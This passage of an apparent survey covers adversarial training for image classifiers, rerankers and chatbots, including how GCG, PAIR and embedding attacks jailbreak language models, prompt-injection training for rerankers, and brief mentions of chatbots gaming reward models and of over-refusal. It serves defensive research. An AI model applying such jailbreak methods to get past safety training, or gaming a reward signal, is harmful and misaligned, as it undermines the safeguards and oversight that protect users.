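In this test, friendly training gained 2.2 points of accuracy on unchanged images but lost 3.9 under AutoAttack. The curriculum network had almost no robustness, although one failed network doesn't show that every curriculum would fail. Its high score under FGSM suggests gradient masking.

The rotating method ranked first, but its network scored higher under twenty-step PGD than under single-step FGSM, even though PGD should do more damage. Its gradients may be pointing the attack in the wrong direction, in which case the network's true robustness could be below 55.74%.

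The results for LAS-AT also vary. On CIFAR-100, Khamaiseh and colleagues measured accuracy under AutoAttack of 21.96% for LAS-AT, 24.90% for plain PGD training and 25.93% for their own method. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, LAS-AT scores 56.26%, while a network of the same size trained with Adversarial Weight Perturbation, which perturbs the weights as well as the images, scores 56.17%. So far, there is little evidence that learning the attack strength brings a large, reliable gain.

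### Robust overfitting

A more basic problem with many comparisons between training attacks is that the results depend on when training stops. In ordinary training, developers can usually continue until the network fits its training data almost perfectly without making it worse on new images. But adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls late in training while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found this on four datasets and under the max norm and the Euclidean norm.

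On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% just after a scheduled cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet at ε = 4, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this decline is gradual, and it also affects networks trained with many-step attacks.

Saving the best checkpoint avoids most of the loss in robust accuracy, but choosing it on the test set would inflate the result, so Rice and colleagues chose it using 1,000 images held out from the training set. For a ResNet-18, the checkpoint chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, close to the 53.3% of the best checkpoint. They also tried penalizing large weights and altering the training images in two ways, but none of these methods alone was clearly better than early stopping.

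Early stopping removed the apparent advantage of TRADES, then a leading method. Its developers had reported 56.6% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% on the same kind of network under the same attack by stopping plain PGD training early. The published TRADES result had also relied on an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%.

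This also changes how to read the gains from milder attacks. In the table comparing curriculum, dynamic and friendly training, the baseline was the 2017 network, which scored 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The early-stopped network scored about 12 points higher under an attack with the same number of steps. The networks and training schedules weren't identical, but the best friendly network gained only four points over that baseline. A developer comparing two training attacks should therefore choose the best checkpoint for both in the same way.

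### Trading ordinary accuracy for robustness

TRADES remains useful because it lets a developer choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, its loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the unchanged image. The second penalises changes in the output under attack, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms.

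For example, two networks might each choose between two classes. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 on the unchanged image and 0.45 on the attacked one, so it misclassifies the attacked image. Network B gives 0.55 and 0.52, so it classifies both images correctly, but with low confidence.

| Network | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
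| A | 0.105 | 0.453 | 0.56 | 2.83 |
| B | 0.598 | 0.002 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Training selects A when β = 1 and B when β = 6. Real networks show the same trade-off. In results that Zhang and colleagues quote for a wide CIFAR-10 network, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 49.14% to 56.61%.

The attack and the loss can be adjusted together. When Zhang and colleagues added their early-stopped attack to TRADES at ε = 8, accuracy on unchanged images rose to 86.60%, and accuracy under PGD fell slightly to 55.98%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) instead adjusts the penalty for each image. It multiplies the KL term by one minus the probability the model gives the correct class under attack, so images with a lower probability get more weight.

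### Where the CIFAR-10 record came from

The top entry on RobustBench, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), classifies 73.71% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 8. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models on this leaderboard, none published after 2024.

The second entry adds an operation called MeanSparse to the same network. It scored 75.28% under standard AutoAttack, but an attack that approximated the operation's gradient reduced this to 73.10%, below the original network's score. The next three entries score 71.59%, 71.07% and 70.69%.

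The table follows part of the route from the 2017 network to the record. None of these networks used real images from outside CIFAR-10.

| Network | Main changes from the row above | Unchanged images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Rice and colleagues, 2020 | Early stopping, twice the width | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| *Uncovering the Limits*, 2020 | Deeper network, other training changes | 85.29% | 57.14% |
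| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated images, longer training | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Current record, 2024 | Larger network, 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The largest jump, 13.6 points, came with generated images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, 2023) made them with a *diffusion model*, which learns to turn random noise into images. They trained this model only on CIFAR-10's training images, but its output still gave the classifier many new examples. Training on the generated images also eliminated robust overfitting.

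Experiments by Wang, Pang and colleagues help separate the effect of network size from that of image quality. A larger network raised the score from 63.35% to 65.54% with one million generated images and the same training schedule. Image quality mattered more. An earlier project had trained the larger network on 100 million images from an older generator and reached 66.11%. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.69% with 50 million images from a newer generator, using the same batch size and number of epochs.

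The attack hardly changed over this period. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of size 2, and the record network used ten steps of the same size, with the TRADES loss at β = 5. Judging by the measured gains from extra steps, the three added steps account for perhaps one or two of the 30 points that separate the two networks. The rest came from early stopping, other changes to training, larger networks and, above all, more data.

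This division is rough because several things changed at once. Pan and Yao note that RobustBench mixes different networks, training budgets and generated datasets, which makes it hard to isolate how much a training method contributes. They also cite evidence that training on huge generated datasets can make robustness look better than it is.

Generated data has also reduced the drop in accuracy on unchanged images. The record network classifies 93.68% of them correctly, only about one percentage point less than the ordinary network on the leaderboard. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are close to 100%, so the gap with them is larger.

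Scaling up alone probably won't close the remaining gap in robustness. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. The study behind the current record estimates that matching human accuracy on the attacked images, about 90%, would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. Training the record network took more than $10^{21}$.

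Part of the gap also comes from attacked images that no longer match their labels. Three people and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the record network, and the researchers judged 727 of them invalid. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. Preliminary results indicate that training attacks can create such images too. Training on these images teaches the network wrong labels, even though the attack raises the loss.

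## Does robustness to one kind of attack carry over to others?

Robustness usually carries over well to a new attack that searches the same set of allowed inputs as the training attack, but more thoroughly. On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost only about 3 percentage points of accuracy when AutoAttack searched the same set. Robustness can disappear when the new attack uses inputs outside that set, which the training objective doesn't cover. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a similar network that classified 71.0% of images correctly under small max-norm changes, but only 8.9% when the attacker could rotate each image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels.

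### Three norms and some changes that norms describe badly

The max norm counts only the largest change. The *Euclidean norm* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the *L1 norm* is the sum of their absolute sizes. Changing four pixels by 0.1 each gives a max norm of 0.1, a Euclidean norm of 0.2 and an L1 norm of 0.4. Changing only one pixel, by 0.3, gives 0.3 under all three. A max-norm budget of 0.1 therefore allows only the first change, and an L1 budget of 0.3 allows only the second.

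Which model is more robust can depend on which of these budgets applies. Suppose two linear classifiers receive the input (2, 1, 1), whose correct label is +1. The table gives their margins before and after the worst allowed change.

| Weights | No attack | Max-norm budget 1.5 | L1 budget 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 4 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 1 | −1 |

The classifier that spreads its weight resists the L1 attack but not the max-norm attack, and the other does the reverse.

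Many other changes keep an image recognisable. An *elastic* attack warps the image by moving its content small distances in smoothly varying directions. A *JPEG* attack changes the frequency coefficients that the JPEG format uses to store an image. Fog and snow attacks add simulated weather and adjust its details, such as the brightness and direction of the snowflakes, to cause the most errors.

### Thirty-two attacks on the same models

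In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues trained each ResNet-50 network on 100 ImageNet classes against one type of attack at one strength. They then tested the networks against 32 attacks, covering the three norms, elastic warping and JPEG changes at six or seven strengths each.

The range of strengths matters because a weak attack can make robustness seem to carry over when it doesn't. Kang and colleagues chose the weakest version of each attack so that a network trained against it stayed about as accurate as an ordinary one. They chose the strongest version so that it either lowered accuracy substantially or distorted images enough to confuse people.

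Elastic training transferred worst. At strengths of 4 or more, it generally improved accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against all other types. Euclidean training transferred better than max-norm training. At every strength where max-norm training helped, Euclidean training gave slightly lower accuracy against max-norm attacks and higher accuracy against all other types.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), from the same group, added attacks that use fog, snow and a patterned noise called Gabor noise. It scored each network by its accuracy across six strengths of an attack, as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack. The last column averages the scores for six types of attack that none of these networks had trained on.

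| Training attack | Unchanged images | Max-norm score | Average on six unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Max norm, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Max norm, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Max norm, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Euclidean, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Both, ε = 16 and 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Raising the max-norm budget from 4 to 16 made the network look much more robust on the usual test but made it less robust to unseen types of attack. A Euclidean budget of 2,400, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of these images, allows a change of only about 6 in each. Training on both norms took twice as much computation as Euclidean training and gained 0.2 points.

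### Why a trade-off can be unavoidable

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some tasks, no training method can produce one model that resists every kind of attack. Their proof uses an artificial task with two equally common labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. One strong feature, $x_0$, equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

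With $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta = 0.02$ and $p_0 = 0.95$, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the sum of all of them has mean $200y$ and standard deviation 100, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time. A max-norm attacker with a budget of $2\eta = 0.04$ can move the mean of that sum from 200 to −200, but can't change the sign of $x_0$. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn $x_0$ from +1 into −1, but can shift the sum by at most 2.

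A model could therefore rely on $x_0$ and resist the max-norm attack, or rely on the weak features and resist the L1 attack. To see why no combination resists both, compare two groups of attacked inputs:

- Inputs labelled +1, after a max-norm attack on the weak features. Here $x_0$ is +1 with probability $p_0$, and the weak features have mean −η.
- Inputs labelled −1, after an L1 attack that flips $x_0$. Here too $x_0$ is +1 with probability $p_0$, and the weak features have mean −η.

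The two groups have the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels swapped. The model's error rates under the two attacks therefore average at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

A similar proof shows that robustness to both max-norm changes and rotations is nearly impossible, because a rotation can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh note that the distributions in these proofs are much simpler than real data, so experiments are needed to tell whether the same trade-off holds for photographs.

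### Training on several types at once

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training against several types of attack. Both run a separate attack of each type on every image. The *average* method trains on all the examples this produces, while the *worst-case* method trains only on the one with the highest loss for each image. Attack time grows in proportion to the number of types.

On MNIST, they compared these methods with models trained against only one norm. The last column counts an image only if the model resists all three types of attack.

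| Training | Max norm, 0.3 | L1, 10 | Euclidean, 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm only | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 only | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| Euclidean only | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Average | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| Worst-case | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

If one model matched every specialist and its failures overlapped as much as possible, it would score 71.8% in the last column, 19 points more than the best model scored.

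Gradient masking accounts for part of the shortfall. The models trained on all three types learned the same kind of pixel thresholds as the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. An L1 or Euclidean attacker can cross a threshold by concentrating the budget on a few pixels, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so a gradient-based attack doesn't find those changes. The models therefore looked robust to the L1 and Euclidean attacks used in training until Tramèr and Boneh tested them with attacks that need no gradients.

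The loss of robustness was smaller on CIFAR-10. The worst-case method scored 65.7% under max-norm attacks and 62.5% under L1 attacks, compared with 71.0% and 66.2% for models trained against only that attack. It resisted both attacks on 61.1% of images, about 5 points below the best possible score without a trade-off. Training on max-norm changes and rotations gave 65.7% against both, also about 5 points below the best possible score.

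An attacker can also combine attack types, for instance by using half of the allowed rotation and half of the allowed noise. This reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, even though the model had trained on rotations and noise separately. On MNIST, the same combination reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing max-norm and L1 changes had a smaller effect, reducing accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits a proof by Tramèr and Boneh that such mixtures give the attacker no advantage against a linear model.

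### A better search of the combined set

If each separate attack found its own worst input, the worst of those would also be the worst in the combined set. Real attacks fall short, so there is room for a better search. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter merge the attacks into one, *multi steepest descent* (MSD):

1. Calculate the gradient at the current changed input.
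2. From that point, take one step suited to each norm, and project each result back inside that norm's budget.
3. Keep the result with the highest loss, and repeat from there.

The attack can take a max-norm step and then an L1 step, which separate attacks can't do. Each step needs only one gradient, plus a forward pass for each norm. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

| Training | Unchanged | Max norm, 0.03 | Euclidean, 0.5 | L1, 12 | All three |
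|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Euclidean only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Worst-case | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MSD scored 2.7 points lower than the model trained only against max-norm attacks, but higher than the model trained only against Euclidean attacks. The model trained only against L1 attacks is a poor basis for comparison, because it resisted the gradient-based L1 attack used in training but failed against attacks that use only the model's decisions.

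The two simpler methods were also less reliable. The average method did better than the worst-case method on CIFAR-10 but worse on MNIST, where it scored 34.9%, the worst-case method 42.1%, and MSD 58.4%. Maini and colleagues tried a range of training settings on MNIST, and only about 10% of the worst-case runs exceeded 40%, whereas about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%. Weak training attacks therefore caused some of the apparent trade-off between attack types, and a developer who sees a large trade-off should check the attacks before attributing it to the data.

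### Using a measure closer to human vision

All of these methods need a list of attack types. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) instead tries to describe every change that a person wouldn't notice. It measures the distance between two images with *LPIPS*, which passes both through a neural network, normalises the activations in its layers and takes the Euclidean distance between them. Across about 14,000 judgements from online workers, this distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed each kind of attack.

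*Perceptual adversarial training* (PAT) searches for an adversarial image within an LPIPS budget. The search tries to increase a margin loss minus a penalty that applies when the distance exceeds the budget. The next table gives results on 100 ImageNet classes. PAT trained on none of the five attack types, and for these results it calculated distances using the network being trained.

| Training | Unchanged | Max norm | Euclidean | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
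|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| Euclidean | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Warping | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| PAT | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

PAT did worse than each specialist on the attack type that specialist was trained against, but far better on all five types together. One reason is that LPIPS gives similar distances to equally visible changes, so a moderate LPIPS budget covers many attack types. By contrast, a max-norm budget large enough to include warping would also allow very heavy noise.

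PAT's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where it was practical for Laidlaw and colleagues to train on every attack type. The worst-case method resisted all the test types on 21.4% of images, while PAT did so on 21.9% and took a quarter of the time. Calculating distances with a separate network raised PAT's figure to 27.8% but cut its accuracy on unchanged images from 82.4% to 71.6%.

PAT still depends on its choice of distance. A stronger, slower attack within an LPIPS budget reduced the accuracy of the network in the table to 2.4%. *R-LPIPS* (2023) replaced LPIPS with a version designed to resist adversarial examples, and found PAT networks highly vulnerable to attacks bounded by the new measure.

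### Attacks that the developer hasn't seen

A 2023 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, tested models on eight mostly new attacks, including wood-grain patterns, coloured polygons and pixelation. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified an average of 1.6% of ImageNet images correctly across the eight attacks. Adversarial training against max-norm attacks raised this average to 10.0%, and training against Euclidean attacks raised it to 13.9%.

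Some models did better without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer and larger network, scored 19.2% on the eight attacks and 0.0% under a max-norm attack at ε = 4. The best model was DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images and scored 27.7% on the eight attacks. These models differ from the ResNet in size and training data, so the scores aren't a fair comparison of methods. But they do mean that a model's max-norm score is a poor guide to how it will handle other attacks.

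Combining methods helped. On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix to max-norm training raised the average from 41.4% to 47.4% and also improved accuracy on unchanged images. PixMix alters the training images without running an attack. On 100 ImageNet classes, PAT scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best norm-based training. Adding *variation regularisation* raised PAT's score to 29.5%. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) describes this technique as encouraging similar outputs for any two allowed changes to an image.

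### Word swaps and inserted text

Text models show a similar split. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score text, such as the *rerankers* that order search results. Failure is easy to define for these models, since a reranker, for example, should never put an irrelevant passage first.

There were two kinds of attack on passages. Swap attacks edit an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, using typing errors and word shuffles, HotFlip's gradient-guided swaps, or replacements proposed by another language model. Injection attacks either add an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage, succeeding if the passage's score rises, or add the search query to an irrelevant passage. The table gives the average number of edits needed for swap attacks, counting a failed attack as 512 edits, and the attack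 success rate (ASR) for injected sentences.

| Training of the reranker | Typing errors and shuffles | HotFlip swaps | Language-model swaps | Injected sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% |
| Typing errors and shuffles | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% |
| HotFlip | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% |
| PGD on embeddings | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% |
| Injected text | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.20% |
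| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1% |
| All but paraphrases | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32% |

Training the reranker on one kind of swap helped it resist the others but did almost nothing against injected sentences. Training on injected text nearly eliminated failures from injection but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with swaps. The combined method picked one kind of edit at random for each text to limit computation. On every measure, it came close to the best result from training on a single kind of edit, and it also made the reranker slightly better at its ordinary task.

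Even the HotFlip-trained reranker lost to 88.3% of HotFlip attacks within the 512 steps, so training mostly made attackers work harder.

Transfer also depended on the model. For *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, training on injected text raised the number of swaps HotFlip needed from 94 to 142, a larger increase than PGD training produced. The chatbot can also act as an unforeseen attacker, because it can learn to write answers that score well without being good. Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots with the ordinary and combined reward models and had an AI judge compare them. In one setting, the judge preferred the chatbot trained with the combined model in 46.1% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary model in 39.9%.

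### Searching whole scenes instead of small changes

Some failures come from newly generated scenes rather than from changes to an existing image. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) used programs that build a scene from 13 to 69 numbers, which control things like lighting, furniture and a person's pose. The attacker may choose any values, so the threat model covers every scene the program can make.

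The training method, Simple-PAT, runs 16 searches alongside training. Each tries variations on scenes that are currently hard for the network, and together they supply 224 of the 256 scenes in each batch. The other 32 are random. The method regularly restarts the least useful searches so that the 16 don't all converge on similar scenes.

Nugent and Deng then attacked the finished networks with six search algorithms, five of them different from the one used in training, and also tested them on every failure found on other networks. Across four tasks, the worst error was 2.11 times lower than with random training scenes. On the task of estimating a person's pose, the worst average joint error fell from 742 to 389 mm, but the median rose from 16 to 27 mm.

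The protection mostly held when the search algorithm changed but the set of scenes stayed the same. One exception was a simple chair-finding task, where two algorithms not used in training found much larger errors, though these were still smaller than with the other training methods. Training sometimes missed a failure. In 2 of 15 repeated runs on a task of estimating surface angles, the worst error exceeded 40 degrees. Networks from the other runs had an average error of 15.7 degrees on the same scenes, so the failures were particular to those two runs.

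## How can a language model be attacked inside its own training loop?

The programs in Nugent and Deng's experiments built each scene from at most 69 numbers. A user trying to jailbreak a chatbot can choose every word of the prompt, so an attack used in training has far more possibilities to search. It can look for combinations of tokens that produce a harmful answer, which takes thousands of passes through the model, or change the embeddings that represent a request, which takes about twenty. Models trained against embedding attacks often resist typed jailbreaks too, but many also refuse harmless requests.

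### Why text is harder than images

If an attacker has to pick whole tokens, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text. One common kind of jailbreak adds a *suffix*, a string of tokens after the harmful request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes.

The threat model also differs from the one for images, where an attack must leave the correct label unchanged. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) points out that a jailbreak doesn't have to preserve the meaning of any original prompt. The model should avoid harmful answers whatever the prompt.

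Success is also harder to judge, because a chatbot produces an answer instead of a label. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) published *HarmBench*, a standard test with 510 harmful behaviours, and trained a language model to judge the answers. An attack counts as successful if the chatbot clearly tries to comply, even if, for example, the malware it writes has a bug, because the test measures safety training and not programming skill. Earlier tests searched answers for certain phrases, and with that method the attack success rate (ASR) could change by up to 30% depending on how many tokens the chatbot was allowed to write.

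A judge's verdict has no useful gradient, so attacks usually maximise the probability that the model gives a particular *target* answer that agrees to the request. This probability is only a substitute for harm, much as cross-entropy is a substitute for classification error. A model might comply without using the target's wording, or begin with the target and then refuse.

### Searching for tokens with GCG

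*Greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), a 2023 attack, searches for a suffix that makes the target answer likely. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary suffix after the harmful request.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how each possible token swap would affect the target's probability.
3. Run the model on several hundred promising swaps.
4. Keep the best one and repeat.

The second step, which resembles HotFlip, gives rough estimates because swapping a token is a large jump in embedding space. The third step checks these estimates and uses most of the computation. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that five GCG steps take 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes. Five PGD steps would take five of each.

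Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes to make one GCG prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters. To use GCG in training, they borrowed an idea from "free" adversarial training, which carries perturbations over from one batch to the next. Their method, *R2D2*, keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and goes on improving them while the model changes:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool and run five GCG steps on each against the current model.
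2. Adjust the model to make the target answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely.
3. In the same update, train on ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful.
4. Every 50 updates, restart a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

Training took 500 updates over 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. Making 4,000 GCG prompts from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 processor-hours.

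GCG attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. The model also resisted every tested attack better than Zephyr, a chatbot with the same base model but no R2D2 training. But the gain was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's answers. When Xhonneux and colleagues tested the R2D2 model, PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training might need to include several different attacks.

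### Attacking the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the token search by attacking the embeddings directly. For a prompt with tokens $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and embeddings $E(v_1), \dots, E(v_n)$, the attack adds a vector $\delta_i$ to each embedding. No $\delta_i$ may be longer than ε, which is set between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. The attack takes ten gradient steps to search for the $\delta_i$ that make the harmful target most likely.

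Their first method, *continuous adversarial training* (CAT), has a loss with three terms:

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The first term makes the refusal $y$ more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer $\hat y$ less likely. The third trains on an ordinary request $x_u$ with a good answer $y_u$. Training could lower the second term forever by pushing the harmful answer's probability towards zero, so CAT uses cut-offs to limit this.

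The second method, *CAPO*, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a copy saved before training, $p_0$, using the quantity

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}-\log\frac{p_0(y\mid x)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

and minimises $(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$. Suppose the saved copy finds the refusal twice as likely as the harmful answer when nobody attacks it. With β = 0.25, the goal is $h = 2$, so the refusal should become $2e^2$, or about 15, times as likely under attack. Going beyond that raises the loss again. This gives the model less reason to drift towards refusing everything.

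An embedding attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes, about 128 times fewer than the five GCG steps in R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues report that the whole training run takes at least 299 times fewer passes, but they assume 2,000 updates for R2D2, and Mazeika and colleagues report using 500. With 500 updates and nothing else changed, it would take about 75 times fewer.

The trained models were then tested on attacks not used in their training. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against Zephyr trained with CAT, compared with 40% against Zephyr trained with R2D2. CAT worked less well on Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini, where PAIR still often succeeded. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted every attempt by GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. That test had only 40 requests, so the true success rate of each attack could still be as high as 7%.

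With CAPO, training against a single attack step of size ε made models about as robust as training against ten steps, but slightly less useful. Researchers have since tried training with embedding attacks as a defense against prompt injection, and have applied the same kind of attack to a model's hidden layers.

### Why would an attack that nobody can type help?

The perturbed embeddings can't be typed, and they don't closely resemble jailbreaks. Two perpendicular embeddings of average length are 1.4 times that length apart, so a change of 0.1 times that length is far too small to turn one into the other. A jailbreak suffix adds new tokens, while the embedding attack only changes the embeddings of tokens already in the prompt. Image models are often not robust to attacks outside the set used in training, so the success of CAT and CAPO needs an explanation.

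Xhonneux and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that any extra training on refusals would have made the model more robust. They trained Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, using CAPO without an attack, and it became no more robust. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only about four models.

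Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation. *In-context learning* means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. They study a simplified transformer that sees $N$ examples of a linear relationship and predicts the answer for a new input. During training, the attacker can change the embedding of each example by up to ε. Afterwards, a different attacker changes the last $M$ inputs themselves by up to ρ each, which stands in for an adversarial suffix. The squared error under this second attack is at most

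$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The $O$ notation omits constant factors, and the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε makes the fraction smaller, so training against changes to the embeddings can limit the damage from changes to the input.

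This shows that such a transfer is possible in principle, but not that chatbots work the same way. The model is much simpler than a chatbot, and the result gives only an upper limit on the error. The formula for the trained model also reveals a drawback. If the embedding matrix stays fixed and ε becomes very large, every prediction shrinks towards zero. The model then resists the attack by ignoring its examples, much like a chatbot that refuses every request.

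Fu, Ding and Wang showed in 2025 that training on suffixes of one length protects a model against suffixes up to quadratically longer, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026). Doubling the length used in training would then quadruple the length the model can withstand. If this holds widely, developers who train on real tokens can use short suffixes, which have fewer positions to search.

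### Adjusting the embedding matrix

The bound is lowest when the embedding matrix has no very large or very small singular values. Fu and Wang therefore created *ER-CAT* by adding to CAT a penalty on the variance of the singular values. They tested it on six models with six kinds of jailbreak, trying each prompt five times. The table gives the average ASR per attempt across the six attacks. The win rate is the share of ordinary tasks on which an AI judge preferred the model's answer to that of an older reference model.

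| Model | ASR: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
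| Gemma 2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

ER-CAT improved the balance between robustness and usefulness on four models. On Llama 3.1, the win rate fell by 16 points and robustness was slightly lower on average. ER-CAT made little difference on Gemma.

The penalty may not explain the gains, because ER-CAT also weighted the adversarial loss at 0.1 instead of CAT's 0.5. The lower weight alone could make a model more useful and less robust, as happened with Vicuna and Mistral. When Fu and Wang varied the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1.0, they found no clear trend. The table is better evidence about CAT itself, which made all six models more robust but less useful.

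### Covering more kinds of prompts

An embedding attack searches close to the requests in the training data, so it may miss requests worded very differently. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding attacks with rewritten harmful requests made of real tokens. A variant, MixAT-GCG, also uses GCG during training.

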